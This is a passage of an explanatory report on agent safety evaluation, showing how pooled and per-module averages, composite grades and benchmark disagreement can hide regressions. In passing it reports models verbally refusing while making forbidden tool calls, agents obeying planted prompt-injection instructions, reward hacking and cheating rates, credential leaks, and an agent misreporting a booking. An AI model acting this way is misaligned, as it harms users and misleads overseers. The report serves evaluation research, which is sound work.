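# Single Safety Scores for AI Agents: What Averaging Across Modules, Cases and Versions Hides

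## What a single safety score is made of

A safety score for an AI agent is a number, usually a percentage, that summarises how the agent behaved across a set of tests. An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) together with the software, tools, memory and permissions that let it act, for example by searching a mailbox, running a command, changing a record or sending money. Testers put agents through hundreds or thousands of scenarios covering different dangers, and often average the results. The average is short enough for a headline or a release checklist, but it depends on how much each result counts, a choice that seldom gets much attention. For the same results, one ordinary way of averaging can show an improvement and another can show a decline.

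### Why reading the replies is not enough

A tester can judge a chatbot by reading its replies because it produces only text, but an agent's reply is only part of what it does. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, surveyed 40 published test suites and explained why results from text are not enough to judge an agent's safety. An operator can filter a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but filtering cannot undo an email that the agent has sent or a file that it has deleted. One bad decision can affect a whole chain of tool calls, because each call changes the files or accounts that the next one uses. Agents also read web pages, emails and documents from strangers, where an attacker may have planted instructions.

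A model can even refuse a request in words while making a forbidden tool call in the same exchange. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance. One model said it had to follow data protection protocols while it called the tools that query and export clinical data. Even with explicit safety instructions, the six models produced a total of 219 responses that combined a refusal in words with a forbidden tool call. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matching harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call.

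These five were fairly small open models in a bare set-up without memory or planning, so the percentages may not carry over to stronger systems. Even for those systems, though, a refusal rate in chat cannot stand in for a rate of safe actions. A low rate of unsafe actions also does not always mean good judgement. Command R 7B, one of the five, looked safe partly because it seldom used its tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

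### Versions

The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a test of "an agent" tests the harness and the model working together. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark for harness safety, similarly interprets earlier studies as showing that safety depends on the deployed system and not on the model alone.

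A safety score also depends on small settings, such as the wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Cartagena and Teixeira kept the models and tools the same and changed only a passage at the end of this prompt. The wordings included an instruction to verify that an action was authorized and an encouragement to call tools proactively. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call differed between the wordings by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and by 57 for the most affected.

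A score therefore applies to one version of the agent system, meaning a fixed release with its model, harness and settings. Changing the model or editing the system prompt creates a new version. Testers do not always control these changes, because a provider may change how it serves a model, and this can be hard to detect from totals. For this reason, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), best-practice guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact code and all relevant settings.

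### Modules, cases and runs

The word "module" has two senses here, and a reader who confuses them will misread many results. An agent module is a part of the agent system that a developer can test by itself, such as tool routing (the choice of which tool to call), memory or a safety check. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (2026) describes a food-ordering agent, already in use, whose developers divided it into architectural layers and wrote a separate set of checks for each. The checks don't call a language model, and the whole suite runs in seconds.

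A test module, by contrast, is a part of a test suite that covers one kind of risk or behaviour and has its own result. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a suite for agents that operate a computer, has nine, one for each type of planning risk. Test modules do not match agent modules one to one, because they group failures by the kind of harm rather than by the part of the agent at fault. If an agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email, the test suite records the failure under prompt injection, but the fault may lie in the model, in the memory or in a safety check that did not trigger.

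*Harness-Bench* (2026) uses "module" in another sense, to mean one requirement within a single task. An agent that meets three requirements of a data-cleaning job but fails the reporting requirement earns 0.79 of the credit. The phrase "module average" uses the test-suite sense of the word.

A test module consists of cases, each of which is a test scenario with its own rule for what counts as safe. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a typical prompt injection case, in which the agent receives a legitimate task, meets data that contains a planted instruction, and fails if it carries the instruction out. A good rule is based on what happened, because an agent's account of its own work may be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, though the airline's database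 may not contain a reservation.

The rule for scoring a case can itself contain errors. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents in businesses, reports that its original scoring program left out harm checks on 121 of 188 paired scenarios. A later check reclassified 35 suspicious runs as safe, and the overall safety rate moved from 0.880 to 0.885. The models' safety ranking stayed the same, though some close comparisons between pairs changed status. People rank systems on differences as small as this half a percentage point.

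A run is one execution of a case. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so a case that ends safely in one run may end badly in another, and careful testers run each case several times. Anthropic calls a case a "task" and a run a "trial". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls them a "test item" and a "trial", and uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations, which may contain thousands of runs in the sense used here.

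### From a table to one number

All these results fit into one table with a line for every run. An invented extract might look like this:

| Version | Test module | Case | Run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Summarise an email with a planted instruction | 1 | safe |
| 1 | Irreversible actions | Tidy a folder that holds the only backup | 1 | safe |
| 1 | Irreversible actions | Tidy a folder that holds the only backup | 2 | unsafe |
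| 2 | Irreversible actions | Tidy a folder that holds the only backup | 1 | unsafe |

Real tables grow quickly. Cartagena and Teixeira planned a table of 17,496 lines by combining six models, six fields, nine scenarios per field, three system prompts, two phrasings, three levels of supervision and three repetitions. They removed 76 lines that ended in errors, leaving 17,420.

A score is a rule that reduces such a table to one number. Before taking an average, testers have to decide which lines count. *LPS-Bench* excludes runs that break down for technical reasons, unless the agent had already done something unsafe. Testers also have to decide how to combine several runs of one case. If an agent is safe on two runs out of three, they may record two thirds, or they may record a failure because one unsafe run is enough. The difference can be large. CAISI found that five attacks on an agent built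 on a 2024 model succeeded 57% of the time on average, and that trying each attack 25 times raised the figure to 80%.

With one result for each case, two rules suggest themselves. Suppose that a suite has *K* test modules, that module *k* contains *n*ₖ cases, and that the agent is safe on *s*ₖ of them. The module's own rate is *s*ₖ/*n*ₖ. The pooled average ignores the boundaries between modules and divides all safe results by all results:

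$$\text{pooled average} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_K}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_K}$$

The module average takes the rate of each module first and then the mean of the rates:

$$\text{module average} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{s_1}{n_1} + \frac{s_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{s_K}{n_K}\right)$$

The pooled average gives each case the same weight, so a module with more cases counts for more. The module average gives each module the same weight, so a single case counts for more if its module is small. The two averages can differ unless all modules have the same number of cases or the agent does equally well in all of them.

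Some safety scores are pooled rates, calculated from total counts, and others are averages of separate rates. *DEPUTYBENCH* reports a pooled overall rate, while *LPS-Bench* reports a rate for each risk type and then their unweighted mean. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses both methods within one score. It calculates violations in tool use and resource access from total counts, and violations in information flow by averaging the rates for separate tasks. Readers can't tell from the final figure alone which method was used.

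Many published figures are composite scores, single numbers computed from several measurements by a stated rule. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, scores prompt-injection tasks by giving a weight of 0.6 to whether harm occurred, 0.2 to the agent's awareness of the risk and 0.2 to its usefulness. For tasks where the danger comes from the agent's own errors, it counts only the harm. Other rules include gates, which are conditions an agent must meet regardless of its other results. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found the label "safety score" applied to measurements with quite different standards of success, from never leaking a secret to a weighted score for medical safety. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and chose not to combine the different kinds of results into one ranking.

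### One suite, two versions

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A suite has 100 cases in three test modules. In 60 cases, a user asks for something harmful. In 30, a document or web page contains a planted instruction. In the other 10, the agent has a legitimate job during which it could take an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Each version of the agent runs each case once.

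| Test module | Cases | Version 1: safe | Version 2: safe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 60 | 54 (90%) | 59 (98.3%) | +8.3 pp |
| Prompt injection | 30 | 24 (80%) | 27 (90%) | +10 pp |
| Irreversible actions | 10 | 9 (90%) | 4 (40%) | −50 pp |
| Pooled average | 100 | 87% | 90% | +3 pp |
| Module average | | 86.7% | 76.1% | −10.6 pp |

The two rules give almost the same score for version 1 but differ by nearly 14 points for version 2, so a team that had looked only at version 1 might conclude that the choice of rule hardly matters. Both averages are calculated correctly, but version 2 is safer than version 1 by the pooled average and a good deal less safe by the module average.

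Version 2 gains five safe results on harmful requests and three on prompt injection, but loses five on irreversible actions, so its pooled score rises by three percentage points. This offsetting of a bad result on one measurement by a good result on another is called compensation. The module average also allows it, but weights failures differently. Under pooling, each failure lowers the score by one percentage point. Under the module average, a failure lowers the score by about 0.6 points for harmful requests, 1.1 for prompt injection and 3.3 for irreversible actions. The last figure is the largest because each module makes up a third of the score and the irreversible actions module has only ten cases.

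Neither set of weights came from a judgement about harm. Irreversible actions make up a tenth of the pooled average because somebody wrote ten such cases, and the reason may simply be convenience. A harmful request takes a sentence to write, while a test of deletion needs a working environment containing something to delete. Equal weights for the three modules are just as arbitrary until someone justifies them. Neither average shows how much the comparison between versions depends on the weight given to irreversible actions. If harmful requests and prompt injection keep their two-to-one ratio, version 2 scores higher when irreversible actions carry less than about 15% of the weight, and lower when they carry more.

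What neither average shows is the plainest fact in the table, that the agent used to handle nine irreversible actions out of ten safely and now handles four. Anyone who has to build such a number, or to rely on one, can work through eight questions:

1. What is the purpose of the number, and which decision will rest on it?
2. Do the tests have a common meaning, so that it makes sense to average them?
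3. Which modules improved, and which got worse?
4. Which cases failed, and how serious was each failure?
5. Do relationships between the module averages also hold on the same cases or runs?
6. Did the versions face the same cases under the same conditions?
7. Which rule produced the number, and what does it allow to offset what?
8. What must the report give beside the number?

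## What one number is good for

Neither average in the invented suite showed that the agent had become much worse at handling irreversible actions. A single score can still help people choose which agent to buy, compare this month's version with last month's, or explain a choice to someone who won't read the full table. For some of these tasks, one number works better than twenty.

### An order and its weights

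A company that must pick one of five agents needs a ranking, and a table with a column for each risk seldom provides one. If agent A is better on prompt injection and agent B on irreversible actions, somebody has to decide how much weight each risk gets. Without a formula, a manager makes that decision informally, and nobody can check it.

Statisticians have long argued about composite indicators such as the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) describe such indices as an answer to a practical need to rate countries, hospitals or universities, but accept that the choice of components and weights rests on values. A formula at least puts those values in writing, so readers can object to them. In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights works as an exchange rate. If irreversible actions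 weigh twice as much as harmful requests, an agent that loses one point on irreversible actions must gain two on harmful requests to keep its score.

A component's stated weight may differ greatly from its real influence. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who averages three indicators so that publications, teaching and administration count equally. If the indicators are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two each have a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variation in the index, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of these two, but the shares of uncorrelated indicators must add up to 100%.) Giving all three the same variance does not guarantee equal influence either. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, the squared correlation with the index is 0.66 for each of them and only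 0.23 for publications. In six real indices, Paruolo and colleagues found that stated weights hardly ever matched actual influence.

The same thing can happen with agents. If every candidate scores between 97% and 99% on harmful requests and between 40% and 90% on irreversible actions, an equally weighted score ranks them almost entirely by irreversible actions. The buyer may want that, but can't see it from the formula. Whoever publishes the weights should also publish how closely each module's results correlate with the total.

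### Less noise

A rate from a few cases is a poor estimate of how an agent behaves in general. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the rate that an unlimited supply of similar cases would give. For a true rate *p* and *n* independent cases it is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Pooling the modules gives a steadier score. If an agent is safe 90% of the time, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points with 10 cases and about 0.9 points with 1,000. On ten cases, that agent has a 35% chance of a perfect result and a 26% chance of eight or fewer safe results, so many changes in a ten-case module's score will be due to chance.

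A steadier score is useful only if it measures what changed. In the invented suite, the pooled score rose by 3 points, with a standard error of more than 4 points if the two sets of results are independent. The score on the small irreversible-actions module fell by 50 points, with a standard error of about 18, so it gave clearer evidence of a change despite being noisier.

The formula also assumes that each case adds new information. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes 43,090 test prompts made by combining 725 sentence fragments with 32 templates. A model that mishandles one fragment will probably mishandle many of the prompts made from it, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives for 43,090 cases. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction, such as those of an automatic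 judge that calls too many harmless replies unsafe.

### Fewer false alarms

Suppose that a suite has 23 test modules and that a team checks each of them for a change whenever a new version comes out. It uses a statistical test at the 5% level, which means that the test raises an alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has really changed. If the 23 tests are independent and the new version behaves exactly like the old one, the chance of at least one false alarm is

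$$1 - 0.95^{23} \approx 0.69$$

A team that gets a false alarm on two out of three releases will soon stop investigating alarms. A seller can exploit the same chance variation by advertising whichever module's score went up.

Companies can also choose which results to advertise when the differences between modules are real. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs a public tracker of 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, where attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. Both companies can truthfully advertise a first place, and Google could easily leave out that another of its models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a reward-hacking rate of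 62.8%.

A single score that the team chooses in advance needs only one test, with one 5% risk of a false alarm. The formula has to be fixed before anyone sees the results, because otherwise someone could choose whether to report a rise of 3 points or a fall of 10.6, as in the invented suite. The single test can also easily miss a large fall in one module, since a fall of 20 points in one of 23 modules lowers the module average by less than one point.

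A less drastic remedy is the Bonferroni correction. The team keeps all 23 tests but runs each at a significance level of 0.05/23, or about 0.2%, which holds the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. However, each test then misses more real changes. False alarms are therefore a good reason to choose one headline comparison beforehand, but not to discard the other results.

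### A grade that a buyer can read

Most buyers will not study 23 rates with their standard errors. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds benchmarks for AI, has worked on this problem for several years and has changed its grading. Its 2024 benchmark, version 0.5, covered one situation, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and tested seven categories of hazard. Vidgen and colleagues compared the grade they wanted with age ratings for films and games, star ratings for building energy efficiency and car safety, and traffic-light labels on food.

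LlamaGuard, an automatic judge model, first marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The testers then calculated the percentage of unsafe replies in each hazard category and converted it into one of five grades. Only the best grade had a fixed threshold, of 0.1% unsafe replies or fewer. The other four depended on a comparison with a reference model, which was the worst performer in that category among three well-regarded open models. The overall grade was the lowest of the seven category grades, so a good result on hate speech could not make up for a bad one on weapons.

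When models are graded against a reference model, the same rate of unsafe replies can earn very different grades in different categories. The reference gave unsafe replies to 3.0% of the prompts about sex-related crimes and to 0.3% of those about indiscriminate weapons. A model with 1.5% in both categories would have earned the second-best grade in the first and the worst grade in the second. This is defensible, since it holds a model to what others have already achieved, but the grade measures how a model compares with its peers and is a weak guide to how much harm it might do.

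Vidgen and colleagues warned readers not to treat the grades as meaningful signals about safety, and they kept the names of the 13 tested models secret. One reason was that people often disagreed with LlamaGuard, which judged the replies. When they checked 660 replies it had marked unsafe, they agreed on only 358. Another reason was that any benchmark of this kind can reveal weaknesses but can't show that a model has none.

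The successor, AILuminate, covers twelve hazard categories and uses grades much like the old ones. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) say the benchmark needs a single top-level grade because nontechnical users ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release, buy or permit a system.

| Version 0.5 | Unsafe replies | AILuminate | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.1% or fewer | Excellent | 0.1% or fewer |
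| Moderate-low | up to half the reference | Very Good | up to half the reference |
| Moderate | similar to the reference | Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Moderate-high | 2 to 4 times | Fair | 1.5 to 3 times |
| High risk | over 4 times | Poor | 3 times or more |

AILuminate now bases its overall grade on the pooled share of unsafe replies instead of the lowest category grade, so strong categories can again offset a weak one. Suppose there are twelve categories with 1,000 replies each, and the reference rate of unsafe replies is 1% in each. A system gives 2 unsafe replies in each of eleven categories and 35 in the twelfth. Its total is 57 out of 12,000, or 0.475%, which earns "Very Good" overall, although the twelfth category earns "Poor". Under the old rule, the whole system would have been graded "Poor". AILuminate also publishes the category grades, so a careful buyer can find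 the weak category, but the overall grade is meant for people who are unlikely to check them.

A label also tends to hide other limits of the new grades. Ghosh and colleagues report that uncertainty from the automatic judge alone can span several grades, though using the same judge to mark the reference reduces the effect. The reference is a composite of the two best-scoring systems among fairly small, relatively open models, so an unchanged system can slip from "Good" to "Fair" as those models improve. MLCommons (2026) nevertheless wants to make results even easier to read, and its plans for an assurance programme include a risk label that would condense them for decision-makers and non-specialists, for uses including purchasing. Its leaders had conceded earlier, in IEEE Spectrum's *Announcing a Benchmark for AI Safety*, that no single safety metric satisfies everyone for all uses.

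### What happened to the grade when agents arrived

AILuminate's safety grade applies to chat systems and, as MLCommons explains, covers exchanges of one prompt and one reply. For agents, MLCommons (2025) started by asking experts which evaluations they would need if they had to decide whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund.

*Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing an agent separately for each task, such as booking flights, on a series of levels in a set order. The ladder starts with a research stage, followed by tests of whether the agent can do the task and whether it stays within it. The next three levels, which testers may examine in parallel, are protecting confidential information, remaining under the user's control and coping with unusual circumstances. The last two are resistance to attack and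 then general reliability. An agent that fails an early level does not go on to the later ones, so testers also avoid checking the security of an agent that can't do its task.

An illustrative table from MLCommons shows how an average can hide a low score. An imaginary agent for managing a small shop's stock scores 98%, 90%, 95%, 84% and 23% on the five levels with results, for a mean of 78%. The 23% is for handling unusual circumstances, and because of it the agent cannot proceed to the security tests. The ladder is still largely a plan. When McGregor and colleagues wrote in December 2025, no agent had clearly done well enough on any of the tasks examined to leave the research stage.

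A readable summary can also use named groups instead of a number. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an assessment that scored 100 agents on attack surface (the ways in for an attacker), blast radius (the damage a compromised agent could do) and defences, then sorted them into quadrants. Eleven per cent combined a large attack surface with strong defences, and 40% were in a group called "Exposed Giants", a name a manager can understand as quickly as a grade.

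Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) propose a single "Risk Coverage Score" in *AGENTSAFE*, a governance framework for agents. Developers would list what the agent can do and which risks follow from it, then run scenarios for those risks. Each scenario yields measurements such as the time taken to detect a problem, whether the safeguards contained it and how severe the remaining harm was. The score combines these into a standard measure of how fully the safeguards address the listed risks. Khan and colleagues argue that this would allow agents to be compared, allow updates as new risks come to light, and give auditors evidence in place of the checklists they often have now.

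The argument about evidence is persuasive, but it supports using scenarios and keeping their records more than it supports combining the results into one score. Khan and colleagues introduce the score without a formula or weights, so an auditor could not recompute it and readers could not criticize the weights. Updating the list of risks also makes scores harder to compare, because a lower score may reflect a longer list rather than a change in the agent.

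### Which decisions it can serve

A single number works well for tracking one agent on a fixed test suite. If the cases and conditions stay the same, a drop in the score is an easy early warning and a reason to check the detailed results. The score should be a plain percentage, because a grade set relative to a changing reference can change even when the agent hasn't. A steady score is weaker evidence that the agent hasn't changed, because gains on some cases may have cancelled out losses on others.

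A single score can also help with shortlisting, if the list is generous and thorough tests follow. McGregor and colleagues intend their benchmarks as a filter before the buyer's own acceptance tests. A score for one kind of behaviour is safer for this purpose than an overall score. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts in their work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives figures of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next best model and 78% for Grok. Gaps that wide can guide a first selection. But one of the benchmark's authors told IT Brew that simple instructions can sometimes curb the cheating, so a buyer who rules out every model with a poor figure may lose a usable one.

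A composite score is best used to rank systems that already meet every requirement. Among those systems, a strong result in one area can only offset a weaker but still acceptable result in another, and a buyer choosing between acceptable products makes that kind of trade-off anyway. The weights still need to be justified, and candidates whose scores differ by less than the noise are tied.

A single score can justify stopping a release if it is very low, but a high score cannot justify approving one, even though AILuminate's designers had that decision in mind. The software company 1Password tested eight models as agents with access to email and a password vault, in 30 workplace scenarios with three runs each. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* (2026) reports safety scores from 35% to 92%. Every model, including the one at 92%,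 committed critical failures in every run, such as typing real passwords into a fake login page. A company with a pass mark of 90% would have approved the top model. After 1Password gave the models a short document of security advice, several had no critical failures, which is much more useful to know when deciding on a release than the overall score.

The number is no use for finding a fault. An engineer who sees a score drop from 90% to 87% still has to check the separate runs to learn what went wrong.

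## Checking whether the tests measure the same thing

An average of several tests can estimate one property, just as the mean of five thermometer readings estimates a room's temperature. It can also mix several properties, like an average of the room's temperature, humidity and noise level. Both give a single number, which doesn't show which kind of average it is. The difference matters when someone reads the score as "how safe the agent is" and expects it to hold for dangers the suite left out.

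A simple model makes this more exact. Write the score of agent *i* on test *j* as

$$x_{ij} = \mu_j + a_i + b_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here *μ*ⱼ reflects how hard the test is, *a*ᵢ is the agent's general level, *b*ᵢⱼ is how much better or worse the agent does on this test than expected from its general level, and *e*ᵢⱼ is chance. If agents differ mainly in *a*, a few tests are enough and it hardly matters which ones. If they differ mainly in *b*, the average depends on which tests were included, and replacing one test can change the agents' ranking. To tell which is the case, researchers need results from a set of agents that have all taken the same tests.

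### Measures of agreement

Scores on different tests often have different meanings, such as the share of attacks that succeeded or the share of a harmful task that the agent completed. Researchers therefore tend to compare ranks. For Spearman's rank correlation, they number the *n* systems from safest to least safe on each of two tests. If there are no ties, and *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of system *i*, the correlation is

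$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's *ρ* is +1 if both tests rank the systems in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Kendall's *τ* uses the same scale, but is the share of pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Kendall's *W* extends the idea to more than two tests. Suppose that *m* tests rank *n* systems, and add up the ranks of each system to get a sum *R*ᵢ. If the tests agree, some systems collect low ranks everywhere and others high ranks, so the sums lie far apart. If the tests disagree, the sums crowd around their mean. *W* measures this spread as a share of the largest spread possible:

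$$W = \frac{12\sum (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Suppose four tests rank agents A, B and C in the orders ABC, ACB, BCA and BAC. The rank sums are 7 for A, 7 for B and 10 for C, and *W* is 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That may look like weak agreement, but it is slightly less than chance would produce. For *m* tests, *W* and the mean of all the pairwise Spearman correlations are linked by

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

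Random rankings have a mean correlation of zero, so their *W* averages 1/*m* for *m* tests, or 0.25 for four. A lower value means the tests tend to produce opposite rankings.

### Do agent safety tests agree?

Li and colleagues calculated *W* for the four benchmarks they ran on twelve models. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful, multi-step task an agent carries out. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety constraints when under pressure to reach a performance target. Each model faced 50 AgentHarm tasks, 250 AgentDojo cases, 50 InjecAgent cases and up to 80 ODCV-Bench runs.

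*W* came out at 0.10, with a *p*-value of 0.94, which means that random rankings would reach at least this much agreement 94% of the time. By the formula above, the mean correlation between two of the tests was about −0.2. Some of the models changed places dramatically (higher figures are less safe):

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
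| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. The simple mean of its four figures is 0.46, against 0.30 for Claude Opus 4.6, so Opus looks safer on average. But a company whose agent mainly reads email from strangers would care most about AgentDojo, where every attack on Opus succeeded.

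The two prompt injection tests also give conflicting results. Ten models resisted every InjecAgent attack, but 50% to 100% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against each of them. A shared label is therefore weak evidence that two tests belong in one average. Because these ten models tied, InjecAgent also contributed almost nothing to *W*. *W* covers only eleven models because Llama 4 Maverick did not complete AgentHarm. Ranking the rounded figures in the published table gives a slightly different *W* of about 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties, both still below 0.25.

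A low *W* can also come from noise. On AgentHarm, the 95% intervals for GPT-5.4 (score 0.04, interval 0.01 to 0.13) and Minimax M2.7 (score 0.12, interval 0.06 to 0.24) overlap, so chance could explain many of the places in the middle of that ranking. It can't explain Grok's place, because Grok's interval starts at 0.60 and no other model's exceeds 0.33.

AgentDojo's cases come from five simulated workspaces, including a bank and a travel service. In four of them, the models ranked in much the same order, with *τ* between 0.76 and 0.92. Only five models completed the fifth. Averaging over the other four makes sense because they measure much the same thing.

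Li and colleagues take this consistency as confirmation that the scores of 1.00 are real, and suggest that highly capable agents follow every instruction they meet, including planted ones. But a mistake in the program that scores all the workspaces would also make them agree. When a model gives in to every attack on one injection test and to none on another, the raw runs are worth checking, especially since the result depends so heavily on this column. If AgentDojo's order were reversed, the tie-corrected *W* would be 0.56 instead of 0.19.

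Testing more models makes noise a less likely explanation. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on InjecAgent, AgentHarm, AgentDojo and R-Judge. They asked whether a developer choosing a model could use one benchmark score in place of another. In R-Judge, the model reads 571 stored records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe, but takes no action itself. Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but only five completed AgentDojo, too few to draw conclusions about that benchmark.

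The table below shows six of the eighteen. Higher figures are safer. Specificity is the share of harmless records that the model calls harmless. The last column is the simple mean of the other three and does not come from the study.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
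| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Nova Pro | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.42 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the eighteen models on AgentHarm and had the lowest R-Judge specificity. Claude 3 Haiku and Nova Pro have the same mean, but Haiku resisted more injections and wrongly called most harmless records unsafe. Across models with both scores, the Spearman correlation was +0.30 between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

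To check for noise, Wang and colleagues repeatedly split each test into random halves and compared the models' scores on the two. The correlation between halves was at least 0.93 for all three tests. Since scores agree so closely within each test but so poorly across tests, the tests probably measure different things. This check does not cover variation between runs, because they ran each model only once on each test.

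How invalid outputs are scored can also change a model's rank. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid output on only 116 of the 300 InjecAgent cases, and its robustness of 32% is based on those cases alone. It would be 12% if every invalid output counted as a successful attack, and 74% if every one counted as safe.

### Small panels

Across eighteen models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety. Earlier, with only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour.

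Seven models are too few for such a conclusion. If two tests are unrelated, the Spearman correlation still varies from panel to panel with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

which is 0.41 for seven models. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their eighteen, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. A team that checks its tests on a handful of models can therefore find a trade-off that isn't there, or an agreement that isn't there, and average two unrelated tests with a good conscience.

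Eighteen models is also a small sample. The standard deviation is still 0.24, so a modest real relationship could easily produce a figure near zero. When all of one developer's models were removed, the estimate ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer. The *W* of 0.10 is at least as uncertain, because it comes from only eleven models. Neither study can show that the tests are unrelated in general, but both show that the choice of benchmark changed the ranking of the models in their panels.

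### A good score for a fixed answer

Before asking whether two tests agree, it is worth checking that each of them can tell a careful system from a thoughtless one. R-Judge's headline metric has trouble with this. The metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it labels unsafe):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

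Imagine a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply the share of records that really are unsafe, *π*. Its score is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so *π* is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Of the 21 models for which Wang and colleagues had valid R-Judge results, five scored lower than the program, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records, the best result in the panel, but its F1 of 0.702 was barely above the program's score.

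Statisticians have long known about this property of F1, and it gets worse as unsafe records become more common. If 90% of the records were unsafe, the fixed answer would score 0.95. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem because it averages the model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records, so any fixed answer scores 0.5.

A composite that includes such a metric gives credit to systems that exercise no judgement, and averaging the metric with better tests reduces this fault without removing it. Anyone building a suite can easily find these metrics by scoring a few trivial systems, such as one that always answers "unsafe" and one that refuses every request.

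### Would the ranking survive other tests?

Correlations compare tests with each other. The generalizability coefficient, *G*, applies to their average. It estimates how well the ranking by that average would hold up if somebody replaced the tests and conditions with others of the same kind. Suppose that each model takes *n*ₜ tests in *n*꜀ configurations, such as different harnesses. Then

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mt}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mc}}{n_c} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{r}}{n_t n_c}}$$

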